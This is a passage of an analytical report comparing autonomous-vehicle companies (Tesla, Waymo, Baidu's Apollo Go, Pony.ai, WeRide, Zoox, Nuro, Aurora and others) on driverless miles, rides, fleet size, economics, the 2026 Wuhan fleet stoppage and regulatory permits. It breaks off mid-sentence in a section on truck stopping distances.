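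Tesla's case also rests on its cars needing less equipment and mapping. Its robotaxis rely on cameras, with no lidar, radar or high-definition maps, as Elluswamy stressed on the July earnings call (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). High-definition maps record the positions of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights in fine detail, and someone has to make them and keep them current. A car that can interpret an unfamiliar street from its cameras could in principle start work in a new city with much less preparation. Tesla's latest expansion in Austin gives this some support, because it added 247 square miles to the service area less than a month after the previous expansion. That is about as much as Waymo announced in late October across five metropolitan areas. But riders can't book through the app in some parts of Tesla's service area,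 which weakens this evidence, because extending a boundary on a map is much easier than serving everyone inside it.

If the approach works, the same software could also run in cars that customers already own. Tesla has promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). The skipped question was about upgrades for cars with HW3, an older version of Tesla's onboard computer. Many supervised miles may therefore have come from cars that can't run the driverless version without new hardware.

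### Cameras against lidar

Cameras are cheap and capture colour and text, so a car needs them to read traffic lights and signs. But a camera records a flat image, so the software has to infer distances. It usually does this well, but has more trouble when the sun is low, the street is very dark or an object looks like its background. Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark because its laser supplies the light. Radar is much less precise about shape, but it measures speed and works through fog.

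In an August 2026 list of ten lessons from its driverless miles, Waymo wrote that cameras alone can't deliver safe autonomy at full scale, and that it combines all three sensors for redundancy (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Some invented figures show how redundancy is supposed to work. If a camera system misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, a lidar system misses one once in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 10 million encounters.

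Real sensor failures aren't fully independent. Heavy rain degrades both cameras and lidar, and neither can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van. When the sensors disagree, the software has to choose which one to use, and if it chooses wrongly, the car may brake hard for something that isn't there. Extra sensors also don't prevent planning mistakes, such as detecting a cyclist but misjudging what the cyclist will do.

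Lidar should make a car safer, but people disagree about how much. Tesla's driverless cars have carried passengers in several cities using only cameras, but Tesla hasn't yet shown whether they can do so as safely as cars with lidar, or in every kind of weather. When its service began in 2025, Tesla restricted rides in bad weather.

### The "false summit"

In the last of the ten lessons in Waymo's post, Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of AI foundations, called trying to reach full autonomy by improving a driver-assistance system a "false summit." A false summit looks like the top of a mountain until the climber reaches it and sees the real one higher up. Thirumalai argued that only a purpose-built system, hardened by driving with nobody in the car, can reach full autonomy safely, and that neither billions of simulated miles nor millions of supervised ones can replace that experience.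 He didn't name Tesla, but it is the obvious example of a company trying to reach full autonomy through driver assistance.

Part of this argument is right, though Waymo has a commercial interest in making it. When an owner takes over from FSD, Tesla records what the owner did next and has to simulate or guess what the software would have done. Owners also take over early, sometimes well before anything has gone wrong, so the software never has to recover from a bad situation. A driverless car has to handle everything that happens, including mundane tasks such as pulling over somewhere sensible when a tyre goes flat.

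Owners also choose where to use FSD. City driving made up 42% of FSD miles in Tesla's October 2026 safety report, up from 36% a year earlier (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). Most supervised miles are therefore still on highways, which have fewer of the junctions, pedestrians and double-parked vans that robotaxis regularly encounter.

Tesla's own behaviour supports Waymo's view that supervised miles are not enough to justify removing safety monitors. Tesla's customers had been supervising its software for years before it began carrying passengers in Austin, yet it kept a monitor in every passenger-carrying car for seven months. It then used trailing cars, and it opened new cities with small service areas.

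There is more reason to doubt Waymo's stronger claim, that only a purpose-built system can reach safe autonomy. Tesla took software from a driver-assistance program and got it to drive with nobody in the car. When Thirumalai's post appeared in late August, Tesla had driven fewer than a million miles this way, and a sceptic could call it a demonstration. Tesla has now driven 10 million miles across six cities, which makes it a real service. Waymo could reply that a system can run without a driver and still not be safe enough, and 10 million miles is too few to tell whether Tesla's is, particularly for the rarest and worst crashes. But the "false summit" was a prediction about where Tesla's route would lead, and so far Tesla has got further than the phrase suggests.

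In another of its lessons, Waymo warned against using a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands: "You can't build trust with a black box." When something goes wrong, Waymo's engineers can presumably check whether their software detected a cyclist separately from how it responded. This distinction makes little difference to outsiders, since neither company lets the public inspect its software.

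Supervised miles probably helped Tesla build a system that can drive without supervision, and they may partly explain its recent rapid progress. But they can't substitute for driverless miles in a comparison with Waymo, because a human was there to take over if the system made a mistake.

### What owners' records show

Some FSD customers have tried to measure how often they have to take over from the software. They log problems on the car's touchscreen as they happen and upload the records to a shared tracker. In July 2025, the tracker showed one critical disengagement about every 340 miles of combined city and highway driving for FSD version 13.2.9, which Tesla had released that May (Fortune, 2025). Martinez, one of the testers, was scathing about Musk's remark that Tesla was having a hard time finding disengagements.

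That figure is far too old to describe Tesla's current software, but it helps explain why the Austin launch needed monitors. Martinez thought the robotaxis' software performed about as well as the public version. If so, ten cars each driving 160 miles a day would have had about five critical disengagements a day in total.

At the same rate, the fleet of December 2026 would have about 680 serious failures a day, with nobody on board to take over. Tesla could not have kept a service running with that many. Either the software has improved enormously since version 13.2.9, or most of the logged disengagements would never have led to a crash, or the robotaxis drive in easier conditions than the owners did. All three are probably true to some extent, and the tracker's data can't separate their effects.

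The tracker's contributors are also volunteers, and people who enjoy testing FSD aren't typical Tesla drivers. Some may seek out difficult junctions, which would make the software look worse, while others may stick to a commute they know it handles well. Each driver decides what counts as critical, and a nervous driver will take over sooner than a relaxed one. The tracker publicly recognizes its top contributors each week, which rewards people for logging a lot of driving, and that is easiest on highways. Nobody can say whether these biases cancel out. A change in the figure between two software versions is more informative than the figure itself, but only if roughly the same people drove roughly the same roads.

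Tesla has much better data, because its cars report their own crashes. In November 2025 it claimed that North American owners using FSD drove about 5 million miles for every major collision (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). In its explanation of the method, Tesla says the fairest comparison is with manually driven Teslas, since the same equipment records both. It also compares FSD with a national average, which it estimates by dividing total US vehicle miles by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car needed towing. Federal data doesn't split those crashes between highways and other roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla applies the split from its own manually driven cars. The company admits that its assumptions could raise or lower the average, but calls the safety benefit "clear and undeniable".

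Comparing Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven by people removes differences between makes of car, but not differences in when people choose to use FSD. If an owner uses FSD on a clear highway and takes over in a snowstorm, FSD drives the safer miles and the human drives the more dangerous ones. Analyzing highways and other roads separately corrects for only part of this.

The figures of 340 miles per critical disengagement and 5 million miles per major collision could both be roughly right, because owners catch most of the software's mistakes. Together they would imply about 15,000 critical disengagements for every major collision, though this ratio is only an illustration because the software versions and drivers differ. If even one in a hundred of those disengagements would have ended in a crash, version 13.2.9 would have crashed about once every 34,000 miles without a driver to intervene.

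## How do the Chinese robotaxi companies compare?

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese search and AI company Baidu, gave nearly as many driverless rides as Waymo in the third quarter of 2025. A year later Waymo had pulled well ahead, and Apollo Go's largest service had only just begun to reopen after a four-month shutdown. Two other Chinese developers, Pony.ai and WeRide, together have more than 5,000 robotaxis, more than Waymo has, but neither company disclosed in its latest results how far those cars drive without staff or how many rides they give in total.

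### Apollo Go's miles and rides

Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026 and had passed 390 million in total by October 31, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). That total is about 242 million miles, compared with Waymo's 300 million, and it includes driving with staff on board.

Baidu's second-quarter results listed more than 350 million autonomous kilometres, of which more than 240 million were fully driverless, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The driverless distance is about 149 million miles, or 55% of Waymo's total at the end of June.

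The gap in current driving is wider. Apollo Go's cars drove 34 million kilometres (21.1 million miles) in the quarter, or about 1.6 million miles a week, while Waymo's drove an estimated 4.6 million miles a week. If 69% of Apollo Go's driving was fully driverless, as in its lifetime total, its cars drove about 1.1 million driverless miles a week. That share may have changed, because service in Wuhan, its main driverless city, was closed for part of the quarter while driverless service grew elsewhere. Waymo's total for California alone, which is not an estimate, was 33.3 million miles that quarter, over one and a half times Apollo Go's worldwide total for the same period.

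Rides are harder to compare, because 杨's account of the November results includes no worldwide ride total, only a rise of about 170% in driverless orders in Shenzhen from the previous quarter. The third quarter of 2025 allows a better comparison. Apollo Go gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in those three months, 212% more than a year earlier, according to China Daily. The total works out to about 236,000 rides a week.

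Waymo had announced 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, and its California records suggest that it was giving more by the third quarter:

- **California:** Waymo received 3.9 million ride requests in the fourth quarter, 40% more than in the third. The third-quarter figure was therefore about 2.8 million, and at a fulfilment rate of about 95.5% that makes 2.7 million rides, or 203,000 a week.
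- **All cities:** California's fourth-quarter rides were about 70% of the national figure that Waymo announced soon afterwards. If the share was the same in the third quarter, Waymo gave about 290,000 rides a week nationally.

Apollo Go was therefore giving somewhere between 80% and 95% as many rides as Waymo.

For 2026, Apollo Go's mileage gives a rough idea of its rides. Waymo's fleet drives about 8 miles per ride, including empty miles. At that ratio, Apollo Go would have given 2.6 million rides in the third quarter, or 200,000 a week. Its trips may well be shorter than Waymo's, which would make the true number higher. But to match the 500,000 rides a week that Waymo announced in March, Apollo Go would have needed to complete a ride for every 3.2 miles its cars drove. The average Waymo trip in California is 4.25 miles, excluding empty miles, so Apollo Go very probably gave fewer rides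 than Waymo.

| Measure | Apollo Go | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless miles in total, mid-2026 | 149 million | 271 million |
| Miles a week, third quarter of 2026 | 1.6 million, some with staff on board | About 4.6 million, all driverless (estimate) |
| Rides a week, third quarter of 2025 | 236,000, all driverless | 250,000 to 290,000 (estimate) |
| Rides a week, third quarter of 2026 | About 200,000 (rough estimate) | 500,000 or more |

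### What the conversion assumes

Apollo Go's weekly figures are averages over a 92-day quarter. Waymo's announced figures describe a recent week, and a company can choose a good one. The difference slightly favours Waymo when its service is growing.

Waymo counts paid rides, while Baidu counts rides provided to the public, which could include free ones. A free ride tests the software as well as a paid one does, but it is much weaker evidence of demand.

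Baidu reports its "fully driverless" total separately from "autonomous" driving, which implies that the total excludes cars with staff on board. But Baidu doesn't break the total down by city, so outsiders can't check whether it applies the same rule everywhere. The October count of 30 cities for Apollo Go is even looser, because it includes London and Hong Kong, where the company was only testing.

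Differences in trip length could change the ride estimate most. Pony.ai's cars in Zagreb, Croatia, had driven more than 200,000 kilometres and completed several thousand rides by the end of October, according to the company's Hong Kong exchange filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Even if "several thousand" means 9,000, the cars drove at least 22 kilometres for each ride, compared with Waymo's 13. A new service does a lot of driving without passengers, but a mature one in a dense Chinese city centre might drive much less per ride than Waymo does.

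Comparing companies by miles also favours those whose cars drive on faster roads, because a car in slow traffic can complete as many short rides in a day while covering far less distance. The three companies' third-quarter figures don't include average speeds or the mix of road types.

### Pony.ai and WeRide have many cars but little fare revenue

The three companies publish different figures. Apollo Go's fleet size in the table is an estimate that assumes each car drives 160 miles a day, as Waymo's do.

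| | Apollo Go | Pony.ai | WeRide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotaxis | About 1,400 (estimate) | 2,768 on September 30 | More than 2,300 on October 31 |
| Total driving in the quarter | 34 million autonomous km | Not in its results | Not in its results |
| Rides | One city's growth rate | Not in its results | 21 per car per day in China |
| Reach | 30 cities, including tests | Target of 20 cities by the end of 2026 | 13 countries, all vehicle types |
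| Cities with a reported profit per car | Wuhan, before the shutdown | Guangzhou, Shenzhen | Guangzhou |

Pony.ai's fleet has grown 40%, from the 1,975 vehicles that Pony AI (2026) reported in August to 2,768, and the company aims to reach 3,500 by the end of the year. In Guangzhou, it has joined its zones in the city centre and the southern district of Nansha into a single area of more than 1,000 square kilometres (about 390 square miles), larger than any of Waymo's service areas in September. Pony.ai also runs driverless cars to Shenzhen's airport.

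WeRide's fleet of about 4,100 Level 4 vehicles includes buses and street sweepers, so only its 2,300 robotaxis are comparable to Waymo's. WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports that about 600 of the robotaxis are in the Middle East, up from about 400 at the end of July.

The financial results suggest that many of these cars are not yet carrying paying passengers all day. WeRide's robotaxi revenue passed 100 million yuan ($15 million) in the third quarter, but more than 90% of it came from abroad. That leaves roughly 10 million yuan for China, where WeRide had about 1,400 robotaxis at the end of July. If each had given 21 rides a day, they would have completed 2.7 million rides in the quarter and earned less than 4 yuan (about $0.55) per ride. If a ride brought in 20 yuan instead, it would take only 500,000 rides to earn 10 million yuan, and about 260 cars could provide those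 at 21 a day.

Other possible explanations are that WeRide gives away many of its rides or that its partners keep most of the fares. WeRide may also calculate its average only from the cars in service that day. That would be reasonable, but multiplying the average by the whole fleet would then overstate the total.

Pony.ai's accounts suggest the same. It reported $17.8 million of robotaxi revenue, but this mixes fares with sales of cars to partners, and the company did not disclose the split, as 凤凰网's *昔日明星科技股，跌掉四分之三* (2026) points out. Its filing shows $25.2 million of revenue from all services and $18.0 million from its truck business, which mostly hauls freight. If all the truck revenue counts as services, robotaxi fares and fees brought in at most $7.2 million. That is $33 per car per day for an average fleet of about 2,370 cars, or $1.65 a ride at 20 rides a day.

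Pony.ai reports that fare revenue grew by almost 400% in a year. Some of the cars had only just joined the fleet, and partners who bought cars may collect the fares themselves. But the number of robotaxis a Chinese company has built is a poor guide to how much service it provides.

### What the companies mean by profit per car

All three companies have reached positive "unit economics" in at least one Chinese city, according to the companies themselves or press reports. This means that a car brings in more than it costs to run, but the companies can choose which costs to include. Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026) notes that Pony.ai's calculation leaves out head-office research, the cost of starting service in new cities and expansion abroad. These omitted costs are large. Pony.ai's operating expenses in the quarter were 1.7 times its revenue of $44.6 million, and its operating loss was $68.7 million.

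WeRide announced in November that Guangzhou had become profitable on this basis, but its filing didn't include profit or loss per vehicle, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026). WeRide spent 1.45 times its revenue on research and development, and its adjusted loss grew 22% to 337 million yuan ($50 million). Apollo Go's claim is about Wuhan, where cars peaked at 20 rides a day before the shutdown.

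Pony.ai's insurance costs are more interesting because an outside company sets them. When Pony.ai renewed the policies on its newest cars, the premium per car fell 19%, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% the year before. An insurer that has seen a fleet's claims has a financial reason to judge the fleet's risk correctly. But a premium also depends on what the policy covers, how far the cars drive and how much the insurer wants a growing customer, so it isn't a substitute for a crash rate.

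### Service outside China

The Chinese companies are far ahead of Waymo abroad. All 15 metropolitan areas that Waymo served in October were in the United States. WeRide carries passengers in Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Singapore and the Swiss canton of Zurich, and says it has more driverless robotaxis on the Uber app outside the United States than any other Uber partner. It obtained Spain's first Level 4 passenger-car licence in September. In Madrid, WeRide will supply the technology, Uber will provide the passengers and a company called AVOMO will manage the fleet locally, according to *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (Monika, 2026).

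Apollo Go doubled its driverless fleet in Dubai during the third quarter. It began road tests in London in July with Uber and FREENOW, a taxi app owned by Uber's rival Lyft, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). Passenger service there is planned for 2027. Pony.ai launched its Zagreb service in April and began carrying invited passengers without staff on board in September.

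Expansion plans deserve more caution than services already running. 杨 (2026) writes in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* that Uber and other partners have committed to deploying more than 4,000 Pony.ai robotaxis, but Pony.ai says in its own filing that the agreements for those cars are still under negotiation.

### The Wuhan failure

On the evening of March 31, 2026, dozens of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the road in Wuhan, in central China. 数智研究社 (2026) reports 80 to 100 cars in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, and the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu lists at least 100. Some cars blocked ring roads and elevated highways, and other drivers ran into the back of them. Police attributed the stoppage to a system fault and reported no injuries.

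According to 数智研究社, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their "minimal-risk" response, the action a car takes when it can't continue normally. They stopped where they were, even on fast roads. Stopping is often the safest choice for one car with a broken sensor, but it becomes dangerous when a whole fleet does it at once in live traffic.

The emergency help also failed some passengers. One spent nearly two hours on an elevated road until traffic police arrived. Another reported that the system had cut off every call from the car's emergency button, and that it took more than 20 phone calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Others had less trouble, including a passenger quoted by FintecDaily who reached an agent within seconds, learned that the network was down, then opened the door and left.

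Apollo Go suspended its entire Wuhan service the next day. It began taking bookings again in early August, but only in outlying districts, and users in one of them found no cars available. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. As of early September, Apollo Go had not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed.

The consequences reached other companies. China stopped authorizing robotaxis for several months and resumed in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Some existing services must have kept running, since Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue rose strongly in the second quarter. In June, officials also finished drafting a mandatory national safety standard that would require a car's onboard system to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote assistance.

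### Permits and public data

Chinese cities control much of where and how a robotaxi company can operate. National transport ministry guidelines from December 2023 let cities approve taxis without staff on board in designated areas, with at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. Companies therefore expand one city, and often one district, at a time. Pony.ai needed a new licence in April 2026 to cover more of Guangzhou's city centre. In Shanghai, it has added newly licensed driverless cars to a trial service in the Pudong district and hopes to extend the service to more neighbourhoods.

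Approval in one place doesn't carry over to the next, so a company with capable software may still have a small service area. The number of cities a company lists therefore reflects its success with officials as well as its software. A permit for one airport road also counts the same in that total as a permit for most of Guangzhou.

Companies in China have to report serious crashes to the authorities, but there is no public equivalent of NHTSA's crash reports or the CPUC's quarterly files. Outsiders mostly learn about Chinese robotaxis from earnings reports, police notices and passengers' posts. Baidu describes Apollo Go's safety record as excellent, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from what it has published. No comparable incident at Pony.ai or WeRide is publicly known, but that is weak evidence that none has occurred.

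### Does any Chinese company equal Waymo?

The best case for Apollo Go is based on 2025, when its number of driverless rides tripled from the year before and was close to Waymo's. It has also driven 149 million driverless miles, far more than Tesla's 10 million, and is the only developer besides Waymo with a published driverless record of that size. One could also argue that Chinese streets, crowded with scooters and delivery riders, are harder to drive on than the wide roads of Phoenix.

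That argument was reasonable in the autumn of 2025, but it no longer holds. Waymo's mileage in California alone now exceeds Apollo Go's worldwide, and Apollo Go lost months of service in its most important city to a failure that it hasn't publicly explained. Waymo had a similar problem when its cars stopped in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, but that didn't keep it out of the city for four months. Without crash data, nobody can tell how well Apollo Go's cars handle the harder streets.

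WeRide has the strongest claim to lead in international reach. Its revenue from abroad shows it has a real business there, though its fleet of about 600 cars in the Middle East is small next to Waymo's 4,488. Pony.ai has a larger fleet than WeRide, but its results contain too little about rides and driverless driving to show that it matches Waymo.

It's possible that China's robotaxis together already drive more miles than those in the United States, but the Chinese companies don't publish enough data to tell. If Pony.ai's and WeRide's cars all drove 160 miles a day, they would have covered about 5 million miles a week in the third quarter. Adding Apollo Go's 1.6 million would put the three companies well ahead of Waymo's 4.6 million. Their low fare revenue suggests that the true figure is much smaller.

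## Where do Zoox, Aurora and other developers stand?

Of the remaining American developers, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox is the closest to running a robotaxi business like Waymo's. The public rides in its cars with no employee on board, and in July 2026 it got federal permission to charge passengers. Nuro did not begin testing its robotaxi on public roads without a safety driver until November. Avride and Motional have carried passengers with an employee at the wheel, while Wayve and Mobileye mainly supply technology to carmakers. Aurora leads in driverless trucks, a business Waymo has left, but it had only 25 trucks operating at the end of July.

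### Zoox

Zoox designed its robotaxi from scratch, as a boxy vehicle with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals. US safety standards are written for cars with drivers, so a company that leaves out the controls needs an exemption from NHTSA. Waymo avoids needing one by fitting its equipment to cars that already have these controls.

NHTSA gave Zoox a first exemption in August 2025, which let it demonstrate the vehicle on public roads but not charge fares. Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas the next month and in parts of San Francisco later that year. The July 2026 exemption was the first US approval for paid rides in a robotaxi without human controls, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026).

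News reports disagree about how many vehicles the exemption covers. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) gives 2,500 over two years, while *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) gives 2,500 a year. *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (Inland News Today, 2026), which quotes NHTSA's release, supports the higher figure of up to 2,500 a year for two years, or 5,000 in all. That is almost certainly right, because US law limits this kind of exemption to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months.

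Five thousand vehicles would be slightly more than Waymo's fleet in November, but the exemption only sets a limit, and Zoox still has to build them. That limit could also become too low, because Amazon hopes its plant near Silicon Valley will eventually make 10,000 robotaxis a year, four times the number the exemption allows annually. NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for steering wheels and brake pedals in driverless cars, which would remove the need for exemptions like this one.

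Zoox also needs state approval before it can charge for rides. It planned to start paid rides in Las Vegas in August and to add other markets as it met each state's requirements. In California, it needs deployment permits from both the DMV and the CPUC.

Zoox says more than half a million people had ridden in its vehicles by the end of July. Waymo gives that many rides in a week. Zoox's number of rides was probably well below its number of riders, since one ride can carry four people. If nearly all of those riders came after the Las Vegas service opened, Zoox carried about 11,000 people a week. The rides were free, so ridership is weak evidence of how many people would pay.

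### Nuro, Lucid and Uber

Nuro develops the driving system for Uber's planned robotaxi, Lucid builds the car (an electric SUV called the Gravity), and Uber provides the app and the customers. On November 24, 2026, the three companies announced that they had started driving on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody at the wheel.

Uber, Nuro and Lucid are testing fully driverless rides in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026). These Silicon Valley cities are more than 30 miles south of San Francisco, where the tests are wrongly placed by the title of Moon (2026), *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis in San Francisco*. Electrek reported that Nuro's California DMV permit, granted in May, covers only Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, at up to 45 mph, day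 or night. The speed limit effectively keeps the cars off freeways.

Nuro's path there shows how many steps a company must take between getting a permit and running a service. It began testing the Gravity around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston in December 2025, with a safety driver. Uber employees could book rides from April 2026, still with a safety driver. With the May permit for the Gravity, Nuro was one of six companies that could test without a driver in California, but it didn't use the permit on public roads for six months. Meanwhile, it ran driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas, where it staged encounters with pedestrians and drivers who failed to give way.

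Uber employees are due to ride without a safety driver next. The companies had planned to open the service in 2026 but now aim for the first quarter of 2027. As of June, Nuro's permits did not let it charge passengers or carry them without a safety driver, according to EVMagz, so it also needs further approvals. Uber plans a fleet of at least 35,000 of these cars, nearly eight times as many as Waymo had in November, but that plan is not evidence of how well Nuro's software drives.

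Uber once developed its own self-driving cars but gave up after a fatal crash in Arizona and a lawsuit over trade secrets (Maxwell, 2026, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*). It sold the unit to Aurora in 2020 and now relies on outside developers, including WeRide and Apollo Go abroad. Because Uber can switch to another developer if one fails, its partnerships are a weaker endorsement of each company than they look.

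### May Mobility, Avride and Motional

May Mobility, a Michigan company that uses Toyota minivans, removed the operator earlier than most of its rivals. In December 2023 it began driverless trips for selected residents of Sun City, a retirement community in Arizona with wide, quiet roads. But when it started carrying Lyft customers in Atlanta in September 2025, it did so with an operator on board. The company had given more than 400,000 rides by 2025, most of them with an operator. Because Sun City is an easy place to drive, May Mobility's driverless record there is a poor guide to how it would do in central Atlanta.

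Avride grew out of the self-driving unit of the Russian internet company Yandex. It started carrying Uber customers in Dallas in December 2025, with an employee in the driver's seat. Texas's list of authorized driverless vehicles from late May 2026 included 317 from Avride, far more than from Tesla, although Tesla was already carrying passengers in the state without a monitor. An authorization sets how many vehicles a company may run, but doesn't show how many it does run or whether anyone is in them.

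Motional, which the South Korean carmaker Hyundai controls, shows how long a company can spend at the safety-driver stage. By February 2020, its predecessor had given 100,000 paid rides to Lyft customers in Las Vegas, all with a safety driver. Those rides showed that people would pay to ride in a self-driving car, but not that the car was nearly ready to drive alone. Motional later paused its commercial rides and rebuilt its software around larger neural networks. In January 2026, it announced that it would start a driverless service in Las Vegas by the end of the year.

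### Wayve and Mobileye

Wayve, a London company, trains a single neural network to drive from sensor data without detailed maps. Its approach resembles Tesla's, but it sells its software to carmakers instead of making cars. Nissan announced in April 2025 that it would use the software in its driver-assistance system from the 2027 fiscal year, though drivers will still have to watch the road. Wayve has also been preparing robotaxi trials in London with Uber. It raised $1.05 billion in May 2024 from investors who believe the software will work in many cities and makes of car, but it has little driverless mileage so far.

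Mobileye, an Israeli company, has its products in far more cars than any other developer here. Carmakers had built more than 200 million vehicles with its chips by 2025. Nearly all of those chips run functions that help a human drive, such as collision warnings and lane keeping. In June 2026 Mobileye announced that it would launch its own ride-hailing service in 2027, according to InsideEVs' *Who's Winning The Robotaxi Race?* (2026). Until then it had left that business to its partners.

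Supplying carmakers could be the cheaper way to spread driverless technology, because the customer pays for the car. But neither company yet has a public driverless service to compare with Waymo's.

### Driverless trucks

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driver at the end of April 2025. At first its trucks drove only by day and in clear weather, according to Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). Aurora added night driving that July and driving in fog by early 2026.

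Aurora counts 10 routes across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. TTNews' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) lists them as five pairs of cities: Dallas–Houston, Dallas–Laredo, Fort Worth–El Paso, El Paso–Phoenix and Fort Worth–Phoenix. Aurora apparently counts each direction separately, and Fort Worth–Phoenix combines the two El Paso routes, so the network covers about four stretches of highway. The Fort Worth–Phoenix route still matters commercially because driving its length of about 1,000 miles takes more than 15 hours at 65 mph, and US rules let a truck driver drive for only 11 hours before a long rest.

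| Through | Total driverless miles, as Aurora counts them | Average per month since the previous date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | More than 20,000 | About 10,000 |
| January 2026 | More than 250,000 | About 33,000 |
| June 2026 | Nearly 440,000 | About 38,000 |

The January total comes from Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and the latest total from Aurora (2026). Waymo's cars cover 440,000 miles in less than a day. If Aurora's 25 trucks had shared the recent driving equally, each would have driven about 350 driverless miles a week, less than one round trip between Dallas and Houston. An ordinary long-haul truck drives around 2,000 miles a week, so Aurora's trucks either were parked most of the time or did much of their driving with a person in charge.

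Whether those miles were driverless depends on the definition. A couple of weeks after the 2025 launch, Paccar, which makes the Peterbilt trucks Aurora was using, asked Aurora to put an observer back in the driver's seat. Aurora told Lockridge (2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*) that observers "could be in any seat" because they do not touch the controls in driverless mode. But if the truck has a steering wheel, an observer in the driver's seat can take over, whatever the instructions. Under the definition that applies to Waymo's miles, most of Aurora's 440,000 miles would not count as driverless.

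Aurora responded by buying trucks from another manufacturer. On July 22, 2026, it launched a second generation of trucks, based on the International LT, with nobody in the driver's seat. An employee sometimes rides in the back to help with breakdowns, but Aurora says this person neither drives nor supervises. These trucks are much better evidence of driverless freight than the earlier ones, but on July 29 Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said only "a handful" of the 25 trucks were the new type, according to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The day before, Paccar had said it did not yet plan to take drivers out of its own autonomous trucks.

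Urmson expected 20 to 25 of the new trucks by the end of September and a total fleet of about 200 by the end of the year. Meeting that target depends on Roush, the company that installs Aurora's equipment. If Roush delivered 20 trucks a week from the start of October, it would add 260 by the end of the year, more than enough to meet the target. If it increased deliveries steadily and reached 20 a week only in late December, it would add about 130, and Aurora would miss the target.

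Aurora also reports that its system has caused no collisions in its driverless miles. *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* describes an earlier version of this record as "without any incidents", which is a stronger claim, because Aurora's wording leaves out crashes that it blames on someone else. A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so the whole record equals four or five years of one person's work, and plenty of truck drivers go that long without causing a crash.

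Kodiak is Aurora's closest rival. Since about the start of 2025, it has run trucks with nobody on board on private roads in the west Texas oilfields, hauling sand for Atlas Energy Solutions. Atlas ordered 100 of the trucks. On public highways, Kodiak is slightly behind Aurora. *Heavy Duty Trucking* reported in late September that Kodiak's trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control, and that the company planned to remove the observer by the end of 2026. Kodiak also started hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles that month, with a safety driver behind the wheel.

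Volvo, which builds trucks with Aurora's system installed at the factory, plans to start driverless runs in early 2027. Aurora has applied to test in California with drivers. California requires heavy trucks to complete 500,000 miles in each testing phase, which is more than Aurora's total driverless miles as of June.

### The furthest step each company has reached

The dates show when each company is known to have been at that step, and some are much older than others.

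| Company | Furthest step | Scale | Place | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zoox | Free driverless rides; paid rides planned from August 2026 | More than 500,000 riders in total | Las Vegas, San Francisco | July 2026 | Funk |
| May Mobility | Driverless rides for selected residents | More than 400,000 rides in total, most with an operator | Sun City, Arizona | December 2023 | Company |
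| Nuro | Driverless testing without public passengers | Four cities | Silicon Valley | November 2026 | Faisal |
| Avride | Public rides with an employee at the wheel | 317 vehicles authorized in Texas | Dallas | December 2025 (rides), May 2026 (authorization) | Company, Texas list |
| Motional | Rides with a safety driver | 100,000 paid rides by February 2020 | Las Vegas | January 2026 | Company |
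| Wayve | Contract to supply a carmaker | First Nissan cars due in fiscal 2027 | Japan | April 2025 | Nissan |
| Mobileye | Supply to carmakers | Chips in more than 200 million vehicles | Worldwide | 2025 | Company |
| Aurora (trucks) | Paid driverless freight | 25 trucks, a handful with no observer | Texas, New Mexico, Arizona | July 2026 | TTNews |
| Kodiak (trucks) | Driverless on private roads; observer on public highways | 100 trucks ordered for private roads | West Texas; Dallas–Houston | September 2026 | Lockridge |

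### Why a lead in taxis doesn't carry over to freight

In the early 2020s, the autonomous trucking industry was "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects", according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). Much of the difficulty comes from trucks' speed and weight. Highway freight seems simpler in other ways, since a truck mostly follows a known route with no cyclists and few pedestrians.

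A vehicle's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it needs to brake:

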